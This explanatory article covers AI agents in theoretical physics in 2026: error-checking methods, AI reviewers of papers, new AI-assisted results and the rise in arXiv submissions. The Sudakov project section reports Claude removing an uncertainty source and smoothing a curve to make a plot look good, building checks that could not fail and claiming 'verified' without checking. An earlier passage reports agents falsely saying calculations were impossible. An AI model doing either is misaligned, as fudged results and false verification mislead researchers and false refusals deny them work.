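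Running an agent twice is an easy way to find errors that don't repeat. Opus used the right starting data in its offline run, so comparing its two runs would have exposed the mistake in the other. But it misjudged the infinite series in both runs, and summing the series numerically would have been a better check for that error. If doubling the number of terms, N, halves the remaining error, the error shrinks as 1/N, and if doubling N quarters it, the error shrinks as 1/N².

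A claim that a problem is impossible is hard to check because there is no formula to test. In an early version of Huang's project, agents often said their software couldn't do a calculation when it could. Adding two short text files about the software and requiring agents to consult them before giving up eliminated these false refusals in a trial on 15 papers.

### The mistakes in the Sudakov project

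In TheoPhysEval, experts already had answers they could use to find mistakes. Schwartz had no answer key when he had to find Claude's mistakes in the Sudakov shoulder project, and some of those mistakes looked like successes.

Comparing Claude's early results with output from the simulation program EVENT2 exposed the simplest errors. Some results were off by factors of 2, and Claude had sorted events into bins incorrectly. It corrected these errors after a few tries. When asked to compare its draft with its own notes, Claude found formulas that didn't match.

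For a later plot, Claude dropped one source of uncertainty because it made the uncertainty band too wide, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. The plot looked excellent, with a smooth curve and a plausible band. By that stage Claude had stopped finding errors when asked to look for them, and Schwartz discovered the problem only by examining how it had made the plot. Agreement with data or a simulation is weak evidence when the agent can see the target and adjust its result, so it is safer to withhold some of the comparison data from it.

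Claude also made checks that could not fail. It simplified one formula into a product of two factors, which equals the first factor whenever the second is 1. The formula therefore passed that limiting case whether or not the physics was right. When Schwartz asked Claude to verify another set of formulas, it wrote documents justifying coefficients that were not in the paper. He concluded that Claude would write "verified" without having checked, and told it to show each calculation or admit that it didn't know.

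In other places, Claude had assumed a result instead of deriving it. For example, the draft stated that low-energy radiation raises the C-parameter in proportion to the radiation's energy. Schwartz thought the setup looked wrong and had Claude start again from first principles. The new derivation showed that the increase depends on the square of the radiation's momentum out of the plane of the other particles.

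The definition of C is enough to test this. Three particles of equal momentum at 120 degrees to one another have a C of 0.75. If a fourth particle with 1 percent of their combined momentum leaves at right angles to their plane, C rises to about 0.765. If it travels within the plane, C stays at 0.750 to three decimal places. The slight recoil of the other particles doesn't change either number at this precision. The original statement therefore fails in the limiting case of radiation within the plane.

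The wrong factorization formula was harder to catch, and Schwartz missed it at first because it looked natural. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it, much as Gemini and GLM did with the five-dimensional formulas. Standard tests of the theory, such as checking that the prediction doesn't depend on an arbitrary energy scale, then exposed further errors in the equations and the code.

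Schwartz also had OpenAI's and Google's models check detailed versions of Claude's calculations. The models caught one another's errors, and he took agreement among all three as a good sign. But he found a few places where all three had missed terms. None could correctly apply a standard convention for removing infinities, and a stray log(4π) remained in the result.

These were models from late 2025, and their successors calculate much better. But in September 2026 Sous found that agents on research projects still drifted, made inconsistent choices and forgot results they had established.

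### AI checks of published papers

Karch runs daily checks with Astra and told Kagan-Kans, "Pretty much every paper that I send it, it has something to say." He did not say how many of the comments identified real errors. Researchers' counts in neighbouring fields vary widely.

*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) reports the best record. Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician, used AI to check a few dozen papers and got objections to five, all correct. Some were counterexamples to published theorems. He values the method because he can verify an objection in minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. He does not know how many errors the AI missed.

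In *To Err Is Human* (2025), human experts examined 316 flags raised by a GPT-5-based checker for mistakes in AI papers, and agreed with 83 percent of the flags. The astrophysics audit that claimed 872 major errors has no comparable figure, and was narrower than its publicity suggested. Durrett points out that it screened about 50,000 papers for problems such as plagiarism and chatbot text, but examined only 659 in detail.

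A controlled experiment can measure missed errors as well as false alarms. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 177 errors in copies of 15 new astrophysics papers and gave the copies to 12 AI reviewers. Their own system, Skepthical, found 71 percent of the errors, more than any other reviewer. It checks equations with computer algebra and units with a separate program, recalculates numbers, and reads the cited papers. GPT-5.5, given detailed instructions but no tools, found 61 percent.

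Claude Code found 61 percent of the errors when the prompt spelled out what to check, but only 29 percent when it just asked for a referee's report. With the shorter prompt, the agent read each paper and replied without running any calculations, although it had the tools to do so. Karch might therefore get different comments on the same paper if he changed his prompt.

On the original papers, without planted errors, Skepthical made 106 comments, or about seven per paper. At that rate almost any paper will draw a comment, but it may concern a typo. The judges found only about three of the 106 clearly false. Comments about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30 percent of them were false for astrophysics papers and 67 percent for a similar set of machine-learning papers. Karch's papers are highly mathematical, so he could see a false-alarm rate well above Skepthical's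 average, although Astra is a newer model than any in the study. The judging was largely automatic, and Skepthical's own mathematics module assessed the mathematical comments, which may have favoured Skepthical.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, and AI reviewers do badly when information is missing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers. Together, the AI systems found 93 and missed seven, all of which Litvak had made by deleting information. A theorist who leaves out an assumption may get no warning from an AI reviewer.

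Redoing a calculation uncovers problems that reading doesn't. Huang's agent raised 88 concerns about 47 of the 111 papers, although nobody had asked it to criticise them. It raised only three of these before running a calculation. One of the three was about a molecule whose binding energy to a surface was at least a thousand times too large to be physical, which a reader could notice from the number alone. Karch could therefore have Astra rederive the main result of each old paper, although this takes longer than asking for comments. He already has to judge every comment, so he could also record how many are right, which would be useful because none of these counts covers high-energy theory.

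### Correct answers that nobody understands

An answer can pass every check without anyone knowing why it is true. Malone (2026), in *AI's black box problem*, asks what happens if AI produces answers that people can't or don't understand. The formulas from BootLoops are already close to being such answers. Passing the 30-digit test is overwhelming evidence that a formula is right, but it is not a derivation, so a physicist may still have no idea why the formula has those coefficients.

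Physicists use a derivation for more than confirming the answer. In the axion problem, someone who had only the formula and a successful test at 25 electronvolts might use it at 15, below the threshold. A derivation is also more likely than a list of correct coefficients to contain an idea that solves the next problem.

One reply is that physicists have relied for decades on computer results they could not follow by hand. The flat-plate problem from TheoPhysEval, for example, requires simulating the flow in three dimensions, and no one could check all the arithmetic. Physicists trust such a simulation because they know which equations it solves, can test the program on simpler flows, and can change the speed or viscosity to see what happens. They often come to understand the flow this way without following each step.

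The reply is convincing when an agent hands over a program that a physicist can read and rerun. It is less convincing for a long derivation with a crucial step that nobody can explain, because there may be nothing to vary and no simpler case to try. Even then, a physicist who needs one number for another calculation may reasonably accept the result if it passes enough independent checks. A physicist who wants to know why electrons in a thin layer behave as they do would still have work to do. Laughlin's formula was valuable partly because it gave a picture of how the electrons avoid one another.

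## New results from AI calculations

An agent's work is hardest to check when nobody has found the answer before. In 2026, AI systems helped produce several new results in theoretical physics, including the 15 integrals from Schwartz's BootLoops. Four others came from work on gluons, a nine-loop scattering amplitude, particles on a grid, and the mathematical foundations of the nuclear forces. People did much more of the thinking for some of these results than for others.

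### A formula for gluons

Gluons carry the strong force, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons. A gluon can spin either way around its direction of travel, and physicists call the two possibilities positive and negative helicity. To find the amplitude for n gluons, a physicist can draw every way they might interact, turn each drawing into a mathematical term and add up the terms. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, put the number of terms at around n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, even for the simplest drawings, called trees.

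In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found that when exactly two gluons have negative helicity, nearly all of the sum cancels, leaving a single short term however many gluons there are. When only one gluon has negative helicity, textbooks gave the answer as zero.

The textbook argument relies on counting. Each of the n gluons has a polarization vector, and every term in the calculation pairs each of these vectors with either another polarization vector or a momentum. Physicists can choose the polarization vectors so that pairing any two of them gives zero. A nonzero term would then have to pair all n vectors with momenta, but a tree diagram supplies at most n − 2 momenta, so every term vanishes.

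However, this choice of arrows involves dividing by a quantity that is zero when the gluons line up in a certain way, and then the argument fails. This alignment requires momenta that are complex numbers, or a hypothetical spacetime with two time dimensions and two space dimensions, so it can't occur in an ordinary collision.

People found this loophole. Andrew Strominger of Harvard, David Skinner of Cambridge and Alfredo Guevara of the Institute for Advanced Study believed that the amplitude was not always zero, and Guevara worked out expressions for it. A later paper, *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026), describes the result as confirming an earlier conjecture about where the amplitude is nonzero. But the expressions were unwieldy. The formula has one term for three gluons, two for four, eight for five and 32 for six. The physicists gave the problem to ChatGPT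 in the spring of 2025, but "It just fumbled," Strominger told the Harvard Gazette in *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026).

In January 2026 Strominger took the problem to OpenAI at the invitation of Alex Lupsasca, a former student who worked there. The group gave GPT-5.2 Pro the expressions for up to six gluons. The model simplified them for the case in which one incoming gluon turns into several outgoing ones, saw a pattern, and proposed a formula for any number. With standard factors removed, it amounts to

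A = ∏ ½ [sgn(z_m − z_(m+1)) + sgn(z̄_m − z₁)], with m running from 2 to n − 1

Gluon 1 is incoming, and the others are outgoing, in a fixed order. The number z_m describes the direction of gluon m, and z̄_m is the average direction of gluons 2 to m, weighted by energy. Because momentum is conserved, z₁ is this weighted average for all the outgoing gluons. The function sgn is +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones.

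Suppose three outgoing gluons have equal energies and directions 1, 2 and 3, so that z₁ is 2. Both differences in the first factor are 1 − 2, which is negative, so the factor is −1. The differences in the second factor, 2 − 3 and 1.5 − 2, are also negative, so that factor is −1 too. The amplitude is therefore 1. If the directions are instead 1, 3 and 2.5, the second factor has one positive and one negative difference, so the amplitude is zero.

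The formula needs two more signs for each extra gluon, while the direct sum grows much faster:

| Gluons | Terms in the direct sum, roughly | Signs in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 720 | 8 |
| 10 | 3.6 million | 16 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 36 |

A computer that added a billion terms a second would need about 77 years to do the direct sum for 20 gluons. Physicists have faster methods, so the formula saves less time in practice. But even a fast program gives only one number at a time, while the formula shows that the answer is always −1, 0 or 1, and where it changes.

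Four cases don't prove a pattern, but an internal OpenAI model worked on the problem for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The physicists then spent a week going through the argument and checking the calculations by hand. They confirmed that the formula satisfies the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method of building the amplitude for many gluons from those for fewer, and that it behaves correctly as one gluon's energy falls to zero. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) calls the model's argument a formal proof. Lean users on the Lean Zulip forum (2026) thought this phrase probably meant an ordinary pen-and-paper proof.

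Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study had been curious about these collisions for some 15 years. In OpenAI's own announcement, he said that simple formulas often lead physicists to deeper structures, and that he had long suspected computers could take over the fiddly work of finding such formulas. Nathaniel Craig of the University of California, Santa Barbara, called the work "clearly journal-level research" in the same announcement. *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, called the result genuinely new and asked how far the method would generalize.

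The gluon result also extends to gravity. According to OpenAI's *Extending single minus amplitudes to gravitons*, the team gave GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asked for the corresponding amplitudes for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. Theorists often carry results over from gluons to gravitons, so this was a natural next step, and the gluon paper gave the model a worked example to follow.

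### Nine loops

Tree diagrams give the first approximation to an amplitude. In a tree diagram, the momenta of the incoming and outgoing particles determine the momentum of every inner line. If inner lines form a closed loop, any amount of momentum can circulate around it without changing what goes in or comes out. A Feynman integral, like those in BootLoops, adds up the contributions of all these amounts. Each further loop adds another integration over energy and the three components of momentum. The correction it contributes is usually smaller, like the next term in the pendulum series.

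More loops also mean many more diagrams, and the integrals become entangled with one another. Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former particle theorist, explains in *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (2026), on his blog 4 gravitons, that the work typically grows exponentially or even factorially with the number of loops. Most calculations stop at two or three loops, and the most precise predictions in particle physics use five, according to the Chinese article *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (新智元, 2026).

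Theorists have gone further in planar N = 4 super-Yang–Mills theory, a simplified relative of the theory of gluons with much more symmetry. It doesn't describe the real world, but it is useful for testing methods. For six particles, the answer can be written as a list of "words" made from nine mathematical letters, each word with a coefficient. The words have two letters for every loop, so each added loop multiplies the number of possible words by 81, giving about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ at eight loops and 1.5 × 10¹⁷ at nine. The laws of physics rule out nearly all of these, but 新智元 reports that on one slice of the possible collisions the eight-loop result still has 1.67 billion terms and the nine-loop result more than 30 billion.

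Lance Dixon of Stanford and the SLAC laboratory had led this work, from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023. His group avoids the integrals by using a method called the bootstrap. Like BootLoops, it starts from a very general formula and rules out whatever conflicts with known facts. One such fact is how the amplitude must behave when two particles almost line up, as von Hippel explained in 4 gravitons' *Hexagon Functions IV Steinmann Harder* (2016).

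The two weights on a pulley show how this works. Guess that the acceleration is

a = g (Am₁ + Bm₂) / (Cm₁ + Dm₂)

The acceleration has to be zero when the weights are equal, so B = −A. Swapping the weights has to change only its sign, so D = C. With no second weight it has to equal g, so A = C. These conditions leave only g(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂), which is the correct answer, without using Newton's law of motion. But the method depends on the starting guess. If the guess had allowed squares of the masses, the wrong formula with m₁² and m₂² would also have met all three conditions, and another condition would have been needed to rule it out.

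On 7 August von Hippel challenged AI companies to solve one of the big problems in his former field with no more computing power than an academic could get. One of his suggestions was to calculate nine loops for six particles. He explains in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026), a guest article for Anthropic, that he wanted a problem that seemed to need too much computing power with known methods, because it is hard to judge how difficult an idea was to find until somebody has found it.

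At the end of the month, two physicists at Anthropic told him that they had done it using Claude Fable 5.1, a public model, in Claude Science, the company's harness for scientists. Their prompt stated the problem in one sentence. They told the model that they were going to bed and that it should keep working and report every four to six hours. The model ran for several days.

Claude did the calculation in two ways. One was the direct bootstrap. The other was the method of *An eight loop amplitude via antipodal duality* (Dixon and Liu, 2023), which first calculates a simpler quantity, a three-particle form factor, and then uses an unexpected symmetry to translate it into the six-particle amplitude. At nine loops, the usual version of the second method produced equations with 1.85 million unknowns, too many to fit in memory. Claude reduced the unknowns to 76,000 by using the same symmetry to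 guess part of the answer and by applying other symmetries. It solved the equations in whole numbers, so there were no rounding errors.

The two routes agreed on more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients, according to *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily. Dixon received the result on 1 September and confirmed it after two weeks of checking. He compared the calculation to a house of cards, because one wrong sign ruins the whole calculation. This makes the work exasperating for people, but it probably helps an agent, because mistakes soon become apparent.

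Each route cost $1,000 to $2,000, mostly for running Claude. The Python programs for the direct route needed only about $100 of computing, or 96 processors for a week. The known recipe was therefore affordable for anyone with the patience to program it, whereas von Hippel had expected nine loops to require a new technique to get around the computing limit. Dixon's colleague Kyle Cranmer said he wished their group had had the time and resources to put into the calculation.

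Another group, He Song and two colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published the core data for two to nine loops on 17 September, eight days before Anthropic's announcement. GPT-6 had worked out some of the constraints, but the group had built the framework themselves. This helps gauge the size of Claude's achievement, because it suggests that specialists with modest AI help could reach nine loops at about the same time.

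Dixon took his defeat well. In an addendum to von Hippel's article, he observed that Claude had used methods that he and his collaborators had developed, and had delivered the answer in their format. The work he was checking was in effect also a check on theirs. Von Hippel was less happy about the etiquette. He writes in 4 gravitons' *It Got to My Field* (2026) that he had expected the company to speak to one of the scientists involved before starting, and that he was lucky Dixon didn't seem angry with him.

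Anthropic paid von Hippel about what he would have earned from journalism for the guest article, and he kept control of its message. He has not seen the logs of Claude's work, so the claim that Claude needed so little guidance depends on Anthropic's word, although the correctness of the answer does not. Other physicists can also try similar problems with the same public model, so they should discover any exaggeration fairly quickly.

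### Chiral fermions on a lattice

Craig, who had praised the gluon paper in February, published his own result with AI in October. It concerns a problem in simulating the particles of matter on a computer.

A computer can't handle continuous space, so physicists often replace it with a lattice, a grid of points a small distance apart. This works very well for the strong force but badly for the weak force (which causes some kinds of radioactivity), because the weak force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. Theories with this property are called chiral. The particles of matter, such as electrons and quarks, are called fermions.

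The trouble already appears in one dimension, where a particle's handedness is just the direction in which it moves. In units where the speed of light and ħ equal 1, a massless particle moving to the right has energy E = p, where p is its momentum. On a lattice, the physicist has to replace rates of change with differences between neighbouring points, and the energy becomes

E = sin(pa) / a

For small p, the energy sin(pa)/a is almost exactly p, as it should be. But the energy also crosses zero at p = π/a, where it falls as the momentum rises, which describes a particle moving to the left. The formula therefore describes two particles with opposite handedness, although the physicist wanted only one.

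Replacing the sine with another formula doesn't solve this, because momentum on a lattice repeats after 2π/a, so a smooth energy curve that rises through zero somewhere has to fall through zero somewhere else. Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved in 1981 that the same thing happens in three dimensions under quite general assumptions. Putting chiral fermions on a lattice therefore requires giving up one of these assumptions while still getting the physics right.

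Craig supplied the strategy for a lattice construction that does this, and GPT-6 Astra supplied the detailed proof. In the gluon project, by contrast, the model came up with the formula. Astra's contribution was still substantial, because a strategy for this problem is of little use until someone has shown that the unwanted partners drop out and that the right theory remains as the grid becomes finer. But Craig had already chosen which of the theorem's assumptions to abandon, a choice that any such construction requires.

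### The existence of Yang–Mills theory

The fourth result is a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists had been using successfully for half a century. Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote it down in 1954, and versions of it now describe every known force except gravity. Pure Yang–Mills theory has only the force carriers, such as gluons, and no matter. Physicists calculate with it every day, but nobody had shown that a quantum theory with all the required properties exists in four-dimensional spacetime.

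A simple series shows how a calculation can work without such a proof:

1 − x + 2x² − 6x³ + 24x⁴ − 120x⁵ + …

At x = 0.1, the first five terms add up to 0.9164. The terms go on shrinking until about the tenth, but then they start to grow, and the one with x³⁰ is about 265. The series as a whole has no sum. A physicist who stopped early would nevertheless have a good approximation to something, namely the integral

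∫₀^∞ e^(−t) / (1 + xt) dt

which equals 0.9156 at x = 0.1. Expansions in quantum field theory behave much like this series. For Yang–Mills theory, physicists had the first terms and also simulations on a lattice, and both agreed well with experiment. What they lacked was the counterpart of the integral, an exact object that mathematicians could prove these methods were approximating.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had produced a 1,147-page proof, with a version that a computer could check in Lean. 字母榜's *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) lists further claims in the same announcement, which extend from pure Yang–Mills theory to the full theory of quarks and gluons, and to a unified theory that would contain the Standard Model, physicists' current account of particles and forces.

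Von Hippel had not expected the Yang-Mills problem to be the next famous problem to be solved. In 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), he recalls that people in the field held competing assumptions, so one person might be convinced they had solved the problem while another found the solution quite unsatisfactory. He already had no doubt that AI could solve hard problems, but he thought this one was partly social. OpenAI has published little beyond a rough timeline about how the model worked, so it is difficult to say how much its staff contributed. Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were also working on the problem with AI and later posted their unfinished work.

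OpenAI gave its proof to a committee instead of publishing it. David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for a discovery about Yang–Mills theory, chairs the committee. The other members are Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe is a major figure in the effort to make such theories mathematically rigorous, and Douglas has followed progress on this problem for 20 years.

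Lean had already verified the steps of the proof. The committee had to find out whether the definitions in the Lean file matched those of physics. A physicist should ask the same question about any formal statement written by an agent. In its statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee describes the difficulty as "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

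The theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was a little too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Similarly, a theorem proving only that some quantum theory obeys the usual axioms would be true but nearly worthless, because a theory of particles that never interact obeys them. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. Douglas and colleagues also found that the proof lacked proper credit for the earlier work on which it rests.

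The committee has not yet assessed the more ambitious claims about quarks and unification. It had kept all the material private during its review, which annoyed many people. On 25 November it released the rest with a list of known problems.

The result answers half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each problem. The other half is to prove that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that every particle in it has at least some minimum mass. This is not obvious from the equations, which describe waves that travel at the speed of light. Such waves normally correspond to massless particles. 字母榜 recounts that the apparent lack of mass worried Yang and Mills in 1954, because nature did not seem to contain the massless charged particles their theory implied. Wolfgang Pauli had found something similar earlier but did not publish it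 for that reason.

Many physicists, Karch among them, were unmoved by the existence proof, and von Hippel's account of the problem's history helps to explain why. Few people had worked on it, because it looked too hard and not very urgent, and most physicists didn't know enough of the mathematics. They already trusted the theory because its approximations and simulations work. Simulations even indicate the size of the mass gap, putting the lightest particle of the pure theory at a little under twice the mass of a proton. A proof that the theory exists doesn't alter that number or any other prediction. 4 gravitons mentions one possible use for the proof, in the rare disputed cases where a sceptic might not accept the usual approximations.

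### What counts as a major discovery

Lupsasca, who works for OpenAI and has good reason to be enthusiastic, called the gluon formula "the first significant discovery in theoretical physics that is done by an AI." Seven months later, an editor commented below 张's article on the nine-loop result that AI had discovered no new physics. The editor described AI as a powerful partner that worked within a framework people had proposed but did not yet pose new questions or create new models. The two statements don't really contradict each other, because Lupsasca was counting a new answer to a question experts had been unable to answer, while the editor wanted a new question or a new theory.

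At least three of the four results arguably meet Lupsasca's standard. Strominger's group had been stuck on the gluon formula, Dixon's had been trying to reach nine loops since 2023, and mathematical physicists had spent decades on the existence of Yang–Mills theory. But experts can be stuck for reasons other than difficulty. Strominger said of the gluon problem, "Maybe we'd have figured out a clever trick the next day," and added that they might also never have found it. At nine loops, the main obstacle seems to have been the work of writing the programs.

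Von Hippel's standard has the advantage that he published it before he knew the result. In August he dismissed AI's earlier work on amplitudes as student-level and asked for AI to solve a big outstanding problem on an academic's budget. Claude did this, but in September he described the achievement more modestly, as "a significant next step in an ongoing research program", and thought it was little evidence of whether AI could make field-defining breakthroughs.

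This looks a little like the habit he mocked in August, when he wrote that scholars doubt AI until it reaches their own field. But he had a reason to change his assessment, because the calculation needed less computing than he had believed and another team had nearly done it with less AI. His other main example was to find out whether a theory called N = 8 supergravity gives infinite answers at seven loops. That would test his original idea better if the known methods really do need too much computing there.

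Dixon considers carrying out such a complicated recipe a great success for language models, but he thinks the decisive moment will come when they propose new physical principles before people do. None of the four results meets this standard. People had found the loophole for gluons, developed the bootstrap and chosen the strategy for the lattice. The model may well have had important mathematical ideas of its own about Yang–Mills theory, but the theory dates from 1954 and physicists already believed in it.

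The claim that AI has made no major discovery in physics is fair if "major" means a new principle or an explanation of something in nature, like Laughlin's explanation of the fractional quantum Hall effect. The special gluon alignment can't occur in our spacetime, N = 4 super-Yang–Mills theory is a testing ground, and the existence proof changes no predictions. Craig's construction might eventually be useful in practice if it lets physicists simulate theories that they couldn't put on a lattice before.

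The same standard would exclude almost everything that human theorists publish, including Dixon and Liu's eight-loop calculation, so it is a poor guide to whether AI can do useful research. The standard also depends on what one counts as physics. A mathematical physicist could reasonably call the Yang–Mills proof a major discovery, while a particle theorist who has never needed it could reasonably disagree.

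It is too early to tell whether the new gluon formula will be important. Parke and Taylor's 1986 formula became important because physicists used it as a building block for other amplitudes. Guevara and colleagues write that the role of their amplitudes in Yang–Mills theory is not yet understood. They suggest that the amplitudes may explain why a simplified version of the theory has a rich set of classical solutions even though its tree diagrams seemed to give almost no nonzero amplitudes.

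Von Hippel thinks the nine-loop calculation is most informative about ordinary research. He contrasts its cost of roughly $1,000 with the $15 million OpenAI spent on the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize problem. He has applied for grants that set aside more than $1,000 a year for travel, and thinks a new result is a much better use of the money than airfare.

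## Publishing papers and training students

Theorists are already publishing more because AI has made calculations easier. Physicists usually post a paper on the website arXiv before a journal reviews it. According to Huxiu, arXiv's section for theoretical high-energy physics, hep-th, received about 30 percent more papers from January to October 2026 than in the same months of 2025. In the previous 20 years, its annual growth had never exceeded 8 percent.

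### Counting the papers

Figures like these are easy to get wrong. In February, Peter Woit, who has long criticised the field on his Columbia University blog, searched arXiv and concluded that hep-th submissions had nearly doubled. He withdrew the claim in *Looks Like it is Happening…* (Woit, 2026) after a reader explained that arXiv's search dates a paper by its latest version unless the user selects the original date.

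This makes recent months look busier even when the number of new papers hasn't changed. Suppose physicists post 100 new papers every month and revise each one two months later. Someone who searches at the end of June will find 200 papers for June, 100 of them new and 100 posted in April and revised in June. May will also have 200. April will have only 100, because its own papers have moved to June. Another reader simulated a more realistic version and got the same surge.

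Woit's two counts, each compared with the same period a year earlier, show how much the choice of date matters:

| Period | By latest version | By original date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 780 to 1,192 (up 53%) | 815 to 855 (up 5%) |
| January 2026 | 659 to 1,137 (up 73%) | 544 to 617 (up 13%) |
| First half of February 2026 | 333 to 581 (up 74%) | 276 to 311 (up 13%) |

In *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, Philip Chang (2026) had Claude Code repeat the searches for every year since 2018. Most of the doubling disappeared there too, leaving a modest increase. If papers arrived at random at a constant rate, a difference as large as the one for January and early February combined would occur about 1% of the time.

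The later rise is much too large to be chance. Woit, in *HEP-TH and AI*, counted by original date and found that hep-th grew by about a third over three months in the summer, and by 49 percent in August. In the comments, von Hippel cited another analysis showing a takeoff between April and May. If growth was 13 percent until April, a third from May to July, and 49 percent after that, growth over the ten months would be about 30 percent, so Huxiu's number is plausible.

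### How much of the rise is due to AI

Woit has since written that the increase is "clearly due to LLM use". The timing fits this explanation. In May, the theorist Antoine Tilloy first saw a model, Claude Fable 5, do things on his own problems that he had thought impossible. He judges in *The short age of dragon riders* (Tilloy, 2026) that public models overtook most theoretical physicists at most technical tasks around August.

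Other explanations don't account for such a sudden change. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder cautioned in February that arXiv had changed its rules on who may post, and that the number of scientists keeps growing, especially in China. But stricter rules should reduce the number of papers, and the number of scientists grows gradually. Hep-th received about 20 percent more papers than it would have if submissions had grown by 8 percent, the previous record. AI probably explains most of this excess, although nobody has measured its share directly.

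The number of papers has grown in some other fields too. Dahl (2026) reports in *Is growth always good news?* that journals using the ScholarOne submission system received 33 percent more manuscripts in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after growth of 17 percent in 2025. But the economics blogger paulgp found no sharp rise in economics papers on arXiv, and points out that people may use the time AI saves them to improve their papers or take time off.

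Hep-th may have been especially prone to a surge in papers. Chandra and colleagues remark that researchers sometimes write "incremental papers" by changing the parameters of a published calculation, which is how most contributors to TheoPhysEval made their problems. A theorist could now have an agent work through variations that had never seemed worth a week's work, for a few dollars each, and publish several.

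The excess doesn't measure how many papers involved AI. A physicist who still writes three papers a year but now lets an agent do the integrals adds nothing to the growth. Acknowledgments don't help much, because Woit saw relatively few papers that openly relied on AI results. The count also leaves out papers that arXiv rejected.

### Who will read them

According to Huxiu, Schwartz thinks that many of the new papers are badly written but that their science is probably quite solid. Aaronson compares them to an endless buffet, where even the finest food is of limited use to someone who is already full. Both could be right, since even correct papers take time to read. But Schwartz's view is an impression, because no one has read enough of the papers to say what fraction is sound.

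Woit skimmed the August papers and thought they were, if anything, less interesting than before, but he has had a low opinion of the field for decades. More useful evidence comes from Kevin Zhou, a physicist who tries to at least skim everything in his small specialty in hep-ph, arXiv's neighbouring section for theory closer to experiment. He commented on Woit's blog in February that he had found his first obviously AI-generated paper in late 2024. It made big claims but also included a plot of e^(−x) to show readers what the curve looked like. During 2025, the rate in his specialty rose from one such paper a month to one a week.

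Zhou wrote that the later papers explained more and more coherently why their idea mattered, but the logic disappeared when they had to justify it. His journal club was also struggling to find papers worth discussing. The models behind those papers were much weaker than Astra, so mistakes of this kind may have become rarer. But better models don't necessarily make the papers more interesting. Emil Martinec, a string theorist who finds Claude very useful, expects more derivative and wrong-headed work simply because people can produce it faster.

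If nobody can keep up with new papers, physicists will depend more on colleagues to tell them what to read. Zhou expects them to turn to private chat groups and conversations at the coffee machine. When he was a student, senior physicists told him to check arXiv every day, but some now tell him they no longer read it. Depending on colleagues for recommendations would most hurt physicists outside well-connected departments. An unread paper may still be useful, but only if its formulas are right, because an AI agent can find a formula that no person remembers.

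### What arXiv and the journals require

arXiv has responded by punishing carelessness. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reported in May that arXiv would ban scientists for a year if their papers contained invented references or other obvious signs of unchecked AI output. CERN Courier (2026) describes how this works. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, says the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Another example would be a note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers from an experiment.

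A detection program looks for suspect papers, and readers can report others. After the year is up, the author can ask to return, but may first have to submit work that has passed peer review, typically three times. arXiv normally holds all of a paper's authors responsible. For experimental collaborations with thousands of members, it instead relies on the collaboration to find and discipline the person who posted the paper. In several cases, people outside a collaboration had listed it as an author.

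This rule should discourage people from posting text they haven't read, but it can't do much about correct, properly referenced calculations that interest no one, because those don't break any rules. Sigurðsson says that the number of papers held back for a closer look has climbed even faster than the rejection rate, which puts a major strain on staff and volunteer moderators. Any new detection tool also works only for a short time, because models improve and authors adapt.

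Journals may not be a better filter. Woit found a hep-th paper that looked AI-generated to him and had already appeared in the journal *Nuclear Physics B*. An online detector put the probability that AI had written one paragraph at 84 percent. The physicist Alessandro Strumia replied that such scores mean little, since many authors use AI only to correct their grammar. An anonymous commenter pointed out that arXiv will reconsider a paper it has rejected if a reputable journal publishes it, which gives people with poor papers a reason to try one journal after another.

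The American Physical Society publishes many of the field's leading journals. Its chief publications officer, Rachel Burley, said at a meeting in March that keeping "a human in the loop" was critical for the society's journals, according to APS News' *How are physicists feeling about AI?* (2026). Demers's group is still working on the society's policy statement. One of Demers's own objections to language models is that companies train them on other people's writing, probably including hers, without properly crediting it.

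### Credit

Physicists also have no common way of crediting the models. Craig's paper on chiral fermions is unusually informative about who did what. It calls Astra "essential to this result", a passage Woit quotes in *First Concrete Evidence for String Theory*. It also explains that Craig proposed the strategy, then worked through several rounds with Astra and outside experts before arriving at a proof that Astra had led. Witten's recent paper on the same subject credits Claude Opus 5.5 with technical help, which could mean a lot or very little.

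Chethan Krishnan, another theorist, thanks AI in the same sentence as his colleagues because he learns from both. He also has it write first drafts of some sections, but he regards this as faster word processing rather than AI's main value.

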